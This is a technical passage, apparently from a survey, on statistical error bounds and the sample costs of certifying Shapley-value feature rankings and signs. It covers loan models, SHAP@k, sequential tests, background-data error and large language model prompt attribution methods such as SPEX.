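At 19 model calls per ordering, certifying a ranking takes about 406,000 calls when the margin is 0.1 and 41 million when it is 0.01. Computing all the values exactly would take 1.05 million calls. In the loan example, certifying that debt counted against the applicant would take 96,000 orderings, although the model has only eight coalitions to evaluate.

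Other bounds from earlier sections reduce these numbers. To determine the order of features with a margin of 0.1, unbiased KernelSHAP needs about 39,000 calls instead of 406,000. If every feature's changes have a sample standard deviation of at most 0.1, the empirical Bernstein bound certifies a sign with a margin of 0.01 after about 16,900 orderings instead of 535,000.

If only one pair of features matters, estimating the difference between their Shapley values directly takes fewer calls. The difference formula above expresses it as an average of terms between −1 and 1, each of which requires two calls. By Hoeffding's inequality, (8/g²) ln(2/δ) draws are enough to certify the order. For a margin of 0.1, that is 2,950 draws, or 5,900 calls, regardless of the number of features. The user must choose the pair before drawing this sample, for example by using a separate pilot run. *Antithetic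 Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025) also analyses the variance of the difference between two estimates, since errors shared by both estimates do not affect which one is larger.

The designer of a model can sometimes influence the margin. In *Shapley Context Pruning*, Chen and colleagues train their value function to give each sentence that supports the answer a Shapley value at least 0.15 higher than each irrelevant sentence. If training achieved this margin for every such pair, and outputs ran from 0 to 1, sampling about 2,130 orderings of ten sentences would guarantee that all supporting sentences rank above all irrelevant ones with at least 95% probability (δ = 5%). Their default is 50 orderings.

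### The top k features, give or take ε

A lender who must name four reasons does not need to rank all the features, or even those four. Kariyappa and colleagues therefore look only for the k features with the highest Shapley values, in any order. They require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every feature they select has a true value no more than ε below the k-th highest. In the loan example, with k = 1 and ε = 0.05, either income (0.30) or savings (0.26) would be an acceptable answer.

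The obvious method is to sample until every feature's confidence interval is narrower than ε. But a feature far above the rest clearly belongs on the list, even if its interval is wide. SHAP@k avoids this waste:

1. Put the k features with the highest estimates on the list.
2. Find the listed feature whose interval has the lowest lower end, and the unlisted feature whose interval has the highest upper end.
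3. Stop if that upper end is at most ε above that lower end.
4. Otherwise, sample these two features again and repeat.

If every interval contains its true value when the algorithm stops, no unlisted feature's value exceeds a listed feature's value by more than ε. Any listed feature outside the true top k has displaced a feature that belongs in it, so its value is at most ε below the k-th highest.

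KernelSHAP estimates all features together, so it can use the stopping rule but not the targeted sampling. Kariyappa and colleagues tested both versions on neural networks that had rejected credit applications, with k = 4, ε = 0.005 and δ = 10^-6. In the table below, "separate sampling" means drawing coalitions for each feature independently. The last column adds the number of calls needed for exact values, which is 2^n because they used a single baseline.

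| Data set (features) | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP@k | Separate sampling | SamplingSHAP@k | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit (61) | 221,114 | 27,632 | 397,607 | 27,982 | 2 × 10^18 |
| HELOC (23) | 59,230 | 12,986 | 95,641 | 9,221 | 8.4 million |
| UCI credit approval (15) | 34,336 | 7,275 | 53,460 | 14,485 | 32,768 |
| Give Me Some Credit (11) | 6,883 | 5,593 | 10,501 | 3,184 | 2,048 |

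The new rule saves the most calls on the German credit data, which has too many features for exact computation. On the smallest data set, enumeration beats every sampling method and also gives the complete ranking.

The failure probability of one in a million depends on a normal approximation, which is least reliable for such extreme probabilities. Hoeffding's bound would need about 6 million orderings, or 357 million calls, to make all the intervals equally narrow on the German credit data. The argument also has a gap, because the algorithm checks its intervals after every new draw but makes them only wide enough for a single check.

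If only three features counted against an applicant, a list of the top four will wrongly include one that had no effect or helped. A lender should therefore also check the sign of each listed feature.

### Testing a ranking after the fact

Goldwasser and Hooker start from a user's existing estimates and test how much of the ranking those estimates support. The top-ranked feature leads partly because of luck, which an ordinary test ignores because it assumes the two features being compared were chosen in advance. They instead use a test that Goldwasser developed with other co-authors for normally distributed data. It calculates each p-value on the condition that the observed leader came first.

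In the usual case, where the runner-up is the hardest rival to rule out, the test becomes very simple. With se for the standard error of an estimate, the leader passes at an error rate of α if

(est_1 − est_2) / √(se_1² + se_2²) > z

where z is 1.96 for α = 5%, as in an ordinary two-sided test. Surprisingly, the threshold does not rise with the number of features. When many features are tied, the highest estimate tends to be large, but so does the second highest, and the gap between them does not grow.

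To verify a longer ranking, the procedure tests the top-ranked feature against all the others, then the second feature against all those ranked below it, and so on until a test fails. The chance that any verified rank is wrong is at most α. A variant verifies the top k features as a set by testing each feature in the set against each feature outside it.

In the loan example, 36 separate draws for each feature give standard errors of about 0.01 for income and savings. If the estimates equal the true values of 0.30 and 0.26, the p-value is about 0.4%, low enough to verify income as the top feature. After nine draws, it would be about 15%, too high to verify this. Hoeffding's bound would require 96,000 orderings to guarantee a certificate for the same ranking, because it allows for much more variation than this model has.

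Goldwasser and Hooker tested the procedures on neural networks for five data sets with 12 to 30 features. They chose 30 inputs from each data set and computed each explanation 50 times, with both separate sampling and KernelSHAP. For each input, they measured what share of the 50 runs verified something false. The highest share for any input was 4% at α = 5%, 8% at α = 10% and 12% at α = 20%.

These rates are encouraging, but they include runs that verified nothing, which were common and counted as error-free. At α = 5%, the procedure failed to verify even the top feature on more than a quarter of the German credit inputs. Goldwasser and Hooker also had no exact values for comparison, so they treated the most frequent ranking in the 50 runs as the true one.

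The theory assumes that the estimates are unbiased, independent and normally distributed, with known variances. KernelSHAP and shared orderings do not give independent estimates. In practice, the variances are also estimated from the sample, and these estimates can be badly wrong for models like the earlier rule that outputs 1 only when all 20 features are present.

### Looking more than once

A user whose ranking fails the test will naturally draw more samples and test again, which makes false results more likely. If two features are exactly tied and the user tests them at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, the chance of ranking one above the other at some point is about 19%.

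Goldwasser and Hooker propose two algorithms for this situation. SPRT-SHAP builds on the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. After each batch, it calculates how much better the data fit the observed order than the opposite order or a tie, and it stops once this ratio passes a fixed threshold for every comparison it needs. StableSHAP uses the ordinary p-values instead. When it cannot separate two features, it discards their samples and draws new ones, with a sample size based on the observed gap:

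new draws per feature = (z / (est_i − est_j))² × (s_i² + s_j²)

where s_i and s_j are the standard deviations of the two features' changes.

In the experiments, the highest error rate for any input was at most α whenever an algorithm finished within its budget. StableSHAP's highest error rate was 10% at α = 10% and 20% at α = 20%. SPRT-SHAP was more conservative, with a rate of at most 8% at α = 20%, but it often ran out of budget. It failed to finish ranking the top five features in exact order for nine of ten combinations of data set and α.

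The theoretical protection is weaker than these results suggest. Wald's guarantee applies to a ratio between two hypotheses that the user fixes in advance, but SPRT-SHAP picks the best-fitting values after seeing the data. If two features are exactly tied, such a ratio eventually passes any fixed threshold, so only the sampling budget limits the error. StableSHAP draws fresh samples for each test, which makes the tests independent, but each retry still increases the chance of an error. With an exact tie and three rounds at α = 10%, the chance of a false result is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Dividing α among the rounds would fix this.

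The doubling schedule from the previous section avoids both problems and does not assume normality, because its error bound w covers every check. It certifies a sign once |est_i| > w, and the ranking of two features once their estimates differ by more than 2w. For 20 features and δ = 5%, it certifies a sign with a margin of 0.1 within 16,384 orderings and one with a margin of 0.01 within about 1.05 million. This is two to three times as many as a user who knew the margin in advance would need.

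### What to report when the margins are too small

Any of these procedures may run out of budget before reaching an answer. Both of Goldwasser and Hooker's algorithms then return their estimates with the label "Failed to verify". Users can often still report the signs and comparisons that were settled, even if the full ranking was not.

Suppose a larger loan model has six features, and every estimate is within 0.02 of its true value.

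| Feature | Estimate | Sign | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.21 | positive | 1–2 |
| Savings | 0.18 | positive | 1–3 |
| Employment | 0.15 | positive | 2–3 |
| Account age | 0.03 | positive | 4–5 |
| Debt | 0.01 | undetermined | 4–5 |
| Late payments | −0.09 | negative | 6 |

A feature's best possible rank is one plus the number of features whose estimates are more than 0.04 higher. Its worst possible rank is the total number of features minus the number whose estimates are more than 0.04 lower. Here the top three features are certain as a set. If the lender rejected this applicant, late payments are the only reason that the estimates support. Debt may also have counted against the applicant, but listing it as a reason would be a guess.

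Giving each feature a range of possible ranks is safer than putting tied features into groups. The estimates for income and savings are too close to rank, as are those for savings and employment, but income certainly ranks above employment. Putting all three in one group would hide the difference between income and employment, and any split into smaller groups would imply an order that the estimates do not support.

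*Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) takes a related approach for scores of any kind, returning a set of rankings instead of a single one. If two score vectors are less than ε apart, their sets share at least one ranking. Two runs of a Shapley estimator would meet this condition if each had a Euclidean error below ε/2. The shared ranking may not be the true one, so the method makes explanations more consistent between runs but doesn't guarantee that their order is correct.

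The final report should not describe an undetermined ranking as "equal" or an undetermined sign as "zero". It should give the range of possible values instead. In the table, income's true value could be anywhere from 0.01 below savings' to 0.07 above it, and debt's could be anywhere from −0.01 to 0.03. These ranges show the reader how large an undetected difference could be.

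## Errors that the sampling bound does not count

A certified sign or rank describes the Shapley values of the function the program evaluated, which may differ from the function the user intended. For example, the program might fill in missing features from 100 stored rows instead of the whole population, or from a generator that only approximates the population. Drawing more orderings does not remove the resulting error, because the estimate still converges to the Shapley values of the evaluated function.

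### How errors in the value function carry over

Let v be the intended value function and w the computed one, and suppose they differ by at most η on every coalition. A Shapley value is an average of differences v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Replacing v with w changes each of the two terms by at most η, so it changes the difference, and therefore the average, by at most 2η. If sampling puts est_i within ε of φ_i(w), then

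|est_i − φ_i(v)| ≤ |est_i − φ_i(w)| + |φ_i(w) − φ_i(v)| ≤ ε + 2η

for all features at once. The term 2η is the one that Chen and colleagues add to the sampling bound in context pruning, where w is their learned value function. They train it only to put sentences in the right order, so training does not push η towards zero.

More samples reduce ε but do not affect η. The next table shows the bound for 20 features, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.02.

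| Orderings | Sampling error ε | 2η | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.116 | 0.04 | 0.156 |
| 10,000 | 0.037 | 0.04 | 0.077 |
| 100,000 | 0.012 | 0.04 | 0.052 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.044 |

An estimate of −0.03 could never certify a negative sign here, even after a billion orderings.

The error in feature i's Shapley value reaches the full 2η when w is too high by η on every coalition that contains i and too low by η on every other coalition. Most errors in w have a smaller effect. If w is too high by the same amount on every coalition, the Shapley values do not change. If the errors on different coalitions are independent with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then with 20 features each Shapley value is off by about 0.1σ.

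The same bound applies when a user explains a compressed copy of a model instead of the original. If the two outputs never differ by more than η, no Shapley value differs by more than 2η. However, testing the copy on real data may not be enough to establish η. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) gives the example of two logistic regressions with weights (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1), applied to data in which the first two features are always equal. The models agree on every input that can occur, so their conditional Shapley values are the same. The marginal method combines values from different rows, which creates inputs whose first two features differ. The models disagree on those inputs, so their marginal Shapley values can be far apart.

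### A small background data set

Programs that use the marginal method often store a fixed set of m background rows and average over them for every coalition. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) notes that SHAP tutorials commonly use the first 100 training rows, which is as arbitrary as picking 100 at random. Programs keep the set small to limit computation, since every sampled coalition needs one model call per row.

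The error from a random background set has a simple bound. Averaging value functions also averages their Shapley values, so the program computes the mean of m Shapley values, each with a single row as the baseline. If the output runs from 0 to 1, each of these lies between −1 and 1. The rows are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all n features,

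|φ_i (m rows) − φ_i (population)| ≤ √(2 ln(2n/δ) / m)

This is the bound for sampled orderings, with rows in place of orderings. For 20 features and δ = 0.05, 100 rows guarantee only ±0.37. A bound that goes through η would be looser, at ±0.59 for the same 100 rows, because controlling v on all 2^n coalitions at once replaces ln(2n/δ) with ln(2^(n+1)/δ).

Drawing a new background row for every ordering avoids this additional error. For example, evaluating 1,000 coalitions with 100 stored rows takes 100,000 model calls. The same number of calls is enough for 5,000 orderings of 20 features with a new row for each ordering. The Hoeffding bound is then 0.052, which includes the background error.

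The actual error is usually well below the bound, because the single-row Shapley values vary less than Hoeffding's inequality allows. If their standard deviation is 0.1, a set of 100 rows gives a standard error of 0.01. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger background sets gave more stable SHAP values and rankings for deep learning models, but it did not determine the best size.

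Choosing the rows carefully also helps. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) used kernel thinning, an algorithm that picks a subset whose averages closely match those of the full data for many smooth functions. They explained neural networks on tabular data and measured error against explanations that used the full validation set as background. On four data sets, thinning cut KernelSHAP's mean absolute error by 38% to 40% compared with using the same number of random rows. Across their wider tests, thinning often matched the accuracy of random sampling while using a half to a third as many rows. The selected rows are not independent draws, so the Hoeffding bound above does not cover them.

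### Completions from a learned generator

The conditional method fills in missing features with values from inputs that match on the known features. Data sets rarely contain enough such inputs. If the features are independent coin flips, a coalition of 20 features matches only about one row in a million. Users therefore train a generator to produce the missing values, and its errors become errors in v.

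The relevant measure of the generator's error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For an output between 0 and 1, using the generator's distribution of the missing values instead of the true one changes v(S) by at most this distance, an inequality that Lin and colleagues also use to study how explanations change when the input changes. A generator within 0.05 of the truth for every coalition can therefore shift a Shapley value by up to 0.10. But users cannot normally measure the distance, because that would require many real inputs with the same known values, which the generator was meant to replace.

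Knowing the population exactly does not always help. Take a logical formula F with m variables, and build a population as follows:

- Each variable has a block of 10m yes-or-no features, all of them fair coin flips. The variable is true if an odd number of features in its block are "yes".
- One more feature, c, is "yes" if the variables satisfy F or if the coin flips exactly match those of the explained input.

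The model outputs 1 for the exact match and 0 otherwise. We choose an explained input whose own flips do not satisfy F. Sampling from this population is easy, but computing the conditional Shapley value of c would show whether F is satisfiable.

If F is unsatisfiable, c = "yes" proves that the input is the exact match. Adding c to a coalition then raises v to 1, usually from almost 0, so φ_c is close to 1. If F is satisfiable, c = "yes" could instead mean that the input satisfies F. As long as every block has at least one feature outside the coalition, those features can still be set to satisfy F, so the chance of an exact match is at most ½. A given block comes entirely before c in one ordering out of 10m + 1, so fewer than a tenth of the orderings have at least one block entirely before c, and φ_c is less than 0.55.

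An estimate within 0.2 of the true value would distinguish the two cases once m is at least 2. So unless NP = RP, no fast algorithm can guarantee even this loose additive error for the conditional method on every population that is easy to sample. Under the marginal method, a few hundred orderings are enough to achieve this error for a single feature.

Some populations do not have this problem. Van den Broeck and colleagues point out that conditional probabilities are easy to compute under a naive Bayes distribution. One can therefore draw exact completions, and the additive guarantee holds even though computing the exact scores is NP-hard.

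### Models with random outputs

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If v(S) is the expected score of the answer, the score of a single random answer is an unbiased estimate of it, as with a single random completion. The scores stay within the same range, so the sampling bound already covers this noise, provided that the program samples a new answer each time.

Storing and reusing answers breaks this condition. Suppose the lender's model returned a random "repay" or "default" with the probabilities in the loan example, and the program stored one answer for each of the eight coalitions. The estimate of debt's Shapley value would then have a standard error of about 0.32, and sampling more orderings would not reduce it.

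Averaging also fails to remove error when each estimate is biased. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) defines v(S) as the reduction in the entropy of a model's answers when a user clarifies the ambiguous phrases in S. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are, and estimates from small samples are too low on average. For example, two equally likely answers have an entropy of 1 bit, but a sample of two answers gives 0 or 1 bit with equal probability, so averaging over many such samples gives 0.5 bits. With ten answers per sample, the average is 0.92 bits.

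Lee and colleagues point out that estimating each coalition separately can also make a phrase's contribution negative, although the true contribution never is. Their method samples answers only for fully clarified prompts and derives the other coalitions from that pool, which prevents negative contributions. The bias remains, and it is largest for the fully clarified prompts because each of them has the fewest answers, so the method tends to overstate how much clarification helps.

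### When the distribution is known only within a range

Users often have to estimate the feature distribution from limited data. In *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP score in Explainable Machine Learning*, Cifuentes and colleagues consider independent yes-or-no features where each probability of "yes" is known only to lie in some interval. Each SHAP score therefore also has an interval of possible values.

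One of their examples is a classifier that accepts an input if at most one of its features x, y and z is "yes". For the input with three "no" answers, the score of z is

p_z (3p_x + 3p_y − 4p_x p_y) / 6

where each p is the probability of "yes". Let p_x and p_y be ½. If p_z is ¾, z scores 0.25 and the other two score 0.19, so z ranks first. If p_z is ¼, z scores 0.08 and the others 0.15, so z ranks last.

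For every classifier of this kind, the formula is linear in each probability separately, so a score reaches its maximum and minimum at corners of the region, where every probability is at one end of its interval. The region has 2^n corners. For decision trees, Cifuentes and colleagues proved that deciding whether a score can reach a given threshold is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether it can be exactly zero. Checking that one feature scores at least as high as another throughout the region is coNP-complete, so deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete.

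A rougher interval is easy to compute. If the output runs from 0 to 1, changing one feature's probability by r changes any SHAP score by at most r. For that feature's own score, this holds because the change affects only the values of coalitions without the feature. For another feature's score, both terms in a difference can change by r, but only in the half of the orderings where the feature with the changed probability comes after the one being scored. So if every p_j is known to within r_j, each score is within Σ r_j of its value at the centre of the region. With eight probabilities each known to within one percentage point, the interval is ±0.08.

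Cifuentes and colleagues tested their method on California housing data, with 20,640 rows and eight features converted to yes or no. They trained a decision tree and picked 20 inputs to explain. To set the intervals, they drew five random subsets of the data, took the median of the five estimates of each probability, and allowed one standard deviation on either side. With subsets of about 2,600 rows (12.8% of the data), the ranking of all eight features depended on the choice of distribution for 10 of the 20 inputs. With about 1,300 rows (6.4%), the top three depended on it for 4 inputs. At both sizes, the probabilities were typically uncertain by only about one percentage point. The experiment did not count changes in sign.

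The true probabilities can easily lie outside a margin of one standard deviation. The analysis also assumes that the features are independent, but Cifuentes and colleagues say there is no reason to expect this in housing data.

### Why SHAP rarely reproduced the exact order

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared the public SHAP library with exact SHAP scores for decision trees trained on six data sets with yes-or-no features. They computed the exact scores with all inputs equally likely, and gave the library data drawn from the same uniform distribution. The library ranked the features in the same order as the exact scores for only 113 of 3,200 inputs, or 3.53%.

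| Data set (features) | Inputs | Same order | At most 4 wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| corral (6) | 64 | 0 | 60 |
| mux6 (6) | 64 | 50 | 64 |
| 3of9 (9) | 512 | 63 | 452 |
| xd6 (9) | 512 | 0 | 64 |
| mofn (10) | 1,024 | 0 | 0 |
| parity (10) | 1,024 | 0 | 301 |

Sampling too few coalitions is an unlikely cause. Ten features have 1,022 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, and the library's KernelSHAP has a default budget of more than 2,000 evaluations, which covers them all. Tree SHAP does not sample coalitions. The results also differ sharply between corral and mux6, which have the same number of features.

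The features are independent, so the marginal and conditional methods agree, and the choice between them does not explain the result. But a finite background sample can change the order of the features, especially if several have equal scores. In the rule "(a and b) or c", with all three true in the explained input, a and b both have an exact score of 2/24. Their scores computed from background rows stay equal only if the row "a no, b yes, c no" appears exactly as often as "a yes, b no, c no". For 100 random rows, the probability of this is about 8%. If a broken tie counts as a wrong pair, a few ties are enough to make exact agreement rare, however close the computed scores are to the exact ones.

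A different value function could also have caused the disagreement if the library ran Tree SHAP. One version of that algorithm weights a tree's branches by the training data instead of using background rows, and Van den Broeck and colleagues report that the published algorithm is incorrect as stated. Rerunning the comparison with all 2^n inputs as background rows would remove the background error, so any remaining disagreement beyond rounding would have to come from the algorithm or its value function. The existing comparison counts wrong orders, so it does not show how large the additive errors were.

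Huang and Marques-Silva also argue that even the exact scores are misleading. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. In one example with four features, the model always outputs 1 if the first feature is "yes". The explained input has "no" there but still gets a 1, because the other three features guarantee it. The first feature is therefore irrelevant by their definition, yet its score is −0.17, while the other three score 0.12 each. The negative score is still meaningful, because learning that the first feature is "no" lowers the expected output. Of the 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four features, 62% have at least one input for which an irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one.

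Critics replied that Shapley values and relevance may simply measure different things. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), the same researchers answer that some features with no role in any explanation, or in creating adversarial examples, get the largest scores, while essential ones get zero. They add that advocates had justified Shapley values by claiming that a feature without influence gets zero. But Shapley proved a narrower property, that a feature gets zero if it never changes v, and the first feature in the four-feature example does change v. The dispute is about which v to use, so more accurate sampling cannot settle it.

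### Explainers that predict the values in one pass

A learned explainer is a neural network that estimates all of an input's Shapley values at once, without querying the explained model on many coalitions. FastSHAP trains such a network on KernelSHAP's regression loss. At each step, it draws an input and some coalitions, and adjusts the network so that its outputs better predict the coalitions' values. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) presents SimSHAP, which instead trains the network to match unbiased but noisy estimates of the Shapley values.

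Zhang and colleagues show that SimSHAP's training targets equal the true Shapley values on average, and conclude that a network with enough capacity will converge to those values. Their result does not bound the error of a trained network of a given size, and a network with low average loss could still make large errors on unusual inputs.

FastSHAP makes its outputs sum to v(all) − v(none) by spreading any gap equally over the features. In the loan example, suppose the network predicts 0.33 for income, 0.25 for savings and 0.02 for debt. These sum to 0.60 instead of 0.54, so the correction subtracts 0.02 from each and returns 0.31, 0.23 and 0.00. The correction never increases the Euclidean error, but it can make individual values less accurate. Here the error for savings grows from 0.01 to 0.03.

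Sampling can measure a network's average accuracy without exact Shapley values. For each of a set of test inputs, compute two independent unbiased estimates A and B of the Shapley values, and let g be the network's prediction. The expected value of

Σ_i (g_i − A_i)(g_i − B_i)

is the network's squared Euclidean error, because the noise in A is independent of the noise in B. Comparing g with a single estimate would add that estimate's own variance to the result. If the average squared error over the population is 0.0001, Markov's inequality implies that at most 4% of inputs have a Euclidean error of 0.05 or more. The test does not reveal which inputs those are, and it applies only to inputs from the same population.

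For a guarantee on a single input, the prediction can serve as a surrogate, with h(S) = v(none) + the sum of g_i over the features in S. Sampling fresh random coalitions then corrects it, and the empirical Bernstein bound given earlier for surrogates applies. The correction takes fewer calls if the prediction is good and v is nearly additive. This only works with estimators that sample coalitions, such as unbiased KernelSHAP. It doesn't help when sampling orderings, because h always changes by g_i when feature i joins, so subtracting that change and adding g_i back leaves the estimate unchanged.

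## What practitioners and auditors can claim about large models

Every guarantee so far requires model calls, which are the main computational burden with a large language model. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. Let v(S) be the probability that the model's next word is "approve" when a neutral placeholder replaces every token outside S. Since v(S) lies between 0 and 1, the Hoeffding bound for sampled orderings applies. For ε = δ = 0.05, the bound requires 8,478 orderings, or about 8.5 million calls, to cover all the tokens at once.

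Splitting the same text into 20 passages, each treated as one player, cuts the number of calls to about 102,000. The table also shows unbiased KernelSHAP and exact enumeration. The costs assume $1 per million input tokens.

| Players | Method | Calls | Tokens read | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | Sampled orderings | 8.5 million | 8.5 billion | $8,500 |
| 1,000 tokens | Unbiased KernelSHAP | 33,800 | 34 million | $34 |
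| 20 passages | Sampled orderings | 102,000 | 102 million | $102 |
| 20 passages | Unbiased KernelSHAP | 10,100 | 10 million | $10 |
| 10 passages | Exact enumeration | 1,024 | 1 million | $1 |

With up to 13 passages, enumeration takes fewer calls than unbiased KernelSHAP needs for ε = 0.05, and it has no sampling error. Exact computation is the better choice when a dozen passages are enough.

Shapley values for passages are coarser than those for tokens, and a passage's value is generally not the sum of its tokens' values. Suppose the output is 1 when the tokens a, b and c are all present and 0 otherwise, so each token is worth 1/3. If a and b form one passage and c another, each passage is worth 1/2, although a and b together were worth 2/3. A passage can also score zero because one of its tokens raises the output and another lowers it by the same amount. Splitting only the high-scoring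 passages into tokens saves many model calls but would miss both of these tokens.

The choice of output matters as much as the choice of players. If the service returns only an answer and no probabilities, auditors can record "approve" as 1 and anything else as 0, and the bound for sampled orderings still holds as long as every call draws a new answer. Probabilities are harder to use when answers are long. If a model gives each of 50 words a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.005. When the other coalitions make that answer even less likely, an ε of 0.05 is too large to be informative about any passage. Many researchers use the logarithm of the probability instead, which needs clipping because it has no fixed range.

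### When ε is larger than the values

The Shapley values sum to v(all) − v(none), which is at most 1 in absolute value when v is a probability. If 1,000 tokens all have values of the same sign, the average absolute value is therefore at most 0.001, and at most 19 tokens can exceed the table's tolerance of 0.05. Assigning zero to every token, which requires no model calls, would meet the additive guarantee for at least 981 of them.

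Shapley values with opposite signs can be larger in magnitude because they cancel in the sum. Suppose 500 tokens count toward approval and 500 count against it, and the model outputs 1 when more tokens for approval than against it are present, and 0 otherwise. Each token then has a value of about +0.039 or −0.039. This is the largest average magnitude possible with a 500–500 split, and it is still below 0.05.

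A smaller ε requires many more model calls. To be sure of certifying the sign of a token with a Shapley value of 0.001, the user needs an ε of 0.0005, which takes about 317 million calls with unbiased KernelSHAP and about 85 billion with sampled orderings. Even with only 20 passages, all of the same sign, the average value can be at most 0.05, so ε = 0.05 may leave most signs undetermined. The guarantee is useful when a few players account for most of the effect, but the user usually finds out whether they do only after sampling.

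### Sparse interactions: SPEX and ProxySPEX

Researchers who explain long prompts mostly avoid this cost by assuming that the model has a simple structure. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, handle up to about 1,000 words or sentences. They write v as a sum of the parity terms that OddSHAP also uses, one for each set T of features. They assume that only a few of these terms have large coefficients, and find them as follows:

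1. Choose the masks, which hide some of the words, so that the coefficients fall at random into 256 groups. Do this three times with different groupings.
2. Shift each set of masks in a series of fixed patterns. If a group contains only one large coefficient, the shifts flip its sign in a sequence that identifies T.
3. Take the patterns from an error-correcting code, so that a decoder can recover T despite the noise from the small coefficients.
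4. Subtract the terms found so far from the other groups, which may leave a single large coefficient in some of them, and repeat.

The Shapley value of feature i is −2 times the sum of T's coefficient divided by |T|, taken over all sets T that contain i and have an odd number of members. For the rule "a and b", the coefficient of a alone is −1/4, which gives a its correct Shapley value of 1/2.

SPEX makes about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n calls, where 5 is a rough limit on the size of the interactions. For 1,000 players this is about 38,000 calls, close to what unbiased KernelSHAP needs for ε = 0.05. But SPEX has no comparable error bound. Kang and colleagues leave the theoretical analysis to future work and warn that the method can fail if the model has no sparse structure.

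*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of model calls by about a factor of ten at the same quality of fit. It relies on the observation that when several words interact strongly, smaller groups of those words usually interact too. In two test tasks, over 80% of the subsets made by dropping one feature from an important interaction were also important. Boosted decision trees learn such patterns well, so the method fits trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracts parity terms from them. About 200 terms were enough to match the trees' fit. The trees do less well when the interactions are sparse but do not build on smaller ones.

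The experiments used 2 to 8 times n log₂ n model calls, where n is the number of words in the text. For texts of 256 to 512 words, that is between 4,096 and 36,864 calls. The language models were DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and Llama models with 8 billion parameters. On average, the fit was 15% to 25% better than with a sparse additive model.

Both groups measure the surrogate's fit on random masks that keep each word with probability ½, using R², the share of the variation in v that the surrogate explains. This R² is weak evidence about the error in the Shapley values. With 1,000 words, more than 99.8% of such masks keep between 450 and 550 words, but coalitions of those sizes carry only about a tenth of the weight in a Shapley value.

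Suppose a surrogate matches the model exactly on every coalition with fewer than 600 words, but misses that one word adds 0.5 to the model's output in larger coalitions. A test on 10,000 random masks has about a one-in-a-million chance of including a coalition with at least 600 words, so the measured R² would almost certainly be 1. Yet the surrogate would understate that word's Shapley value by 0.20. A language model could plausibly behave this way, because a text with half its words missing is hard to read and a single word may matter only once the rest makes sense.

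A low R² also doesn't show that Shapley estimates are inaccurate. Butler and colleagues note that SHAP values had an R² below zero in the earlier SPEX experiments, meaning that they predicted the masked outputs worse than a constant would, but exact Shapley values can do this too. In the earlier rule that outputs 1 only when all 20 features are present, each feature has a Shapley value of exactly 0.05. The additive prediction for a random coalition is then about 0.5, while the true output is nearly always 0, so R² is about −275,000.

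Users can still get a guarantee from these surrogates, as from any other, by using fresh model calls to compute a correction. For 1,000 words and residuals that are typically about 0.1 and never exceed 1, the empirical Bernstein bound reaches ε = 0.05 after about 21,000 fresh calls. The guarantee again requires an output with a known range, which the logits (unnormalised scores) and log-probabilities in these experiments do not have.

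### Stated bounds and missing bounds

Chen and colleagues do state a bound in *Shapley Context Pruning*, and they also prove how many orderings preserve the top K sentences. If the K-th and (K+1)-th true values are Δ apart and the learned value function is within η of the true one, then

M ≥ 8 ln(2n/δ) / (Δ − 4η)²

orderings are enough for an output between 0 and 1. The theorem says nothing once 4η reaches Δ. For ten sentences, Δ = 0.15 and δ = 0.05, an η of 0.03 raises the number of orderings from the earlier 2,130 to about 53,000.

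This method calls a network with 3 million parameters that scores sets of sentences, so each call takes very little compute. Chen and colleagues use 50 orderings, which take about 450 calls. Evaluating all 1,024 coalitions of ten sentences would take little more than twice as many calls and remove the sampling error. Their experiments measure how often the sentences that humans marked as relevant rank above the others, and how well language models answer questions from the shortened text. On the first measure, the method scored 0.95 on one multi-step question set and 0.78 on another, where 0.5 is chance. These are reasonable tests of a pruning tool, but the Shapley values describe the small network rather than the language model that reads the shortened text.

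In *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhao and Huai (2026) use confidence bounds to select training data. The players are training examples in the first round and the reasoning steps within the chosen examples in the second. A coalition is worth 1 if a model trained on it returns a set of answers that includes a correct one with valid reasoning, and 0 otherwise. They subtract the Hoeffding error from each estimated Shapley value, then select examples in descending order of the result until the results add up to 1 − α, where α is the accepted risk of failure. This is a sensible precaution, because an example cannot be selected through a lucky estimate alone.

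Each call takes a lot of compute here, since it needs a model trained on a different subset. Even with ten players and δ = 0.25, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 takes about 3,500 orderings. Li and colleagues propose replacing most of the training with approximate updates, but the Hoeffding term does not cover the error of those updates.

The guarantee also assumes that removing a group of players lowers v by at most the sum of their Shapley values plus some ξ, which it adds to the risk. ξ can be large. In the rule that needs a, b and c, removing a lowers the output by 1 although its Shapley value is 1/3, so ξ is at least 2/3. In the experiments, the selected examples or steps were sufficient in 75% to 100% of trials, against a target of 75%. But each setting had at most eight trials, and a method with a 50% success rate would still meet the target in eight trials about 14% of the time.

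In *SkillShapley*, Liu and colleagues evaluate each coalition with a round of agent runs. They start with the empty set, the full set, each step alone and each set missing one step, then choose further coalitions adaptively. The method aims to recover rankings. Because its estimates are biased, a report should not attach an error bound ε to them.

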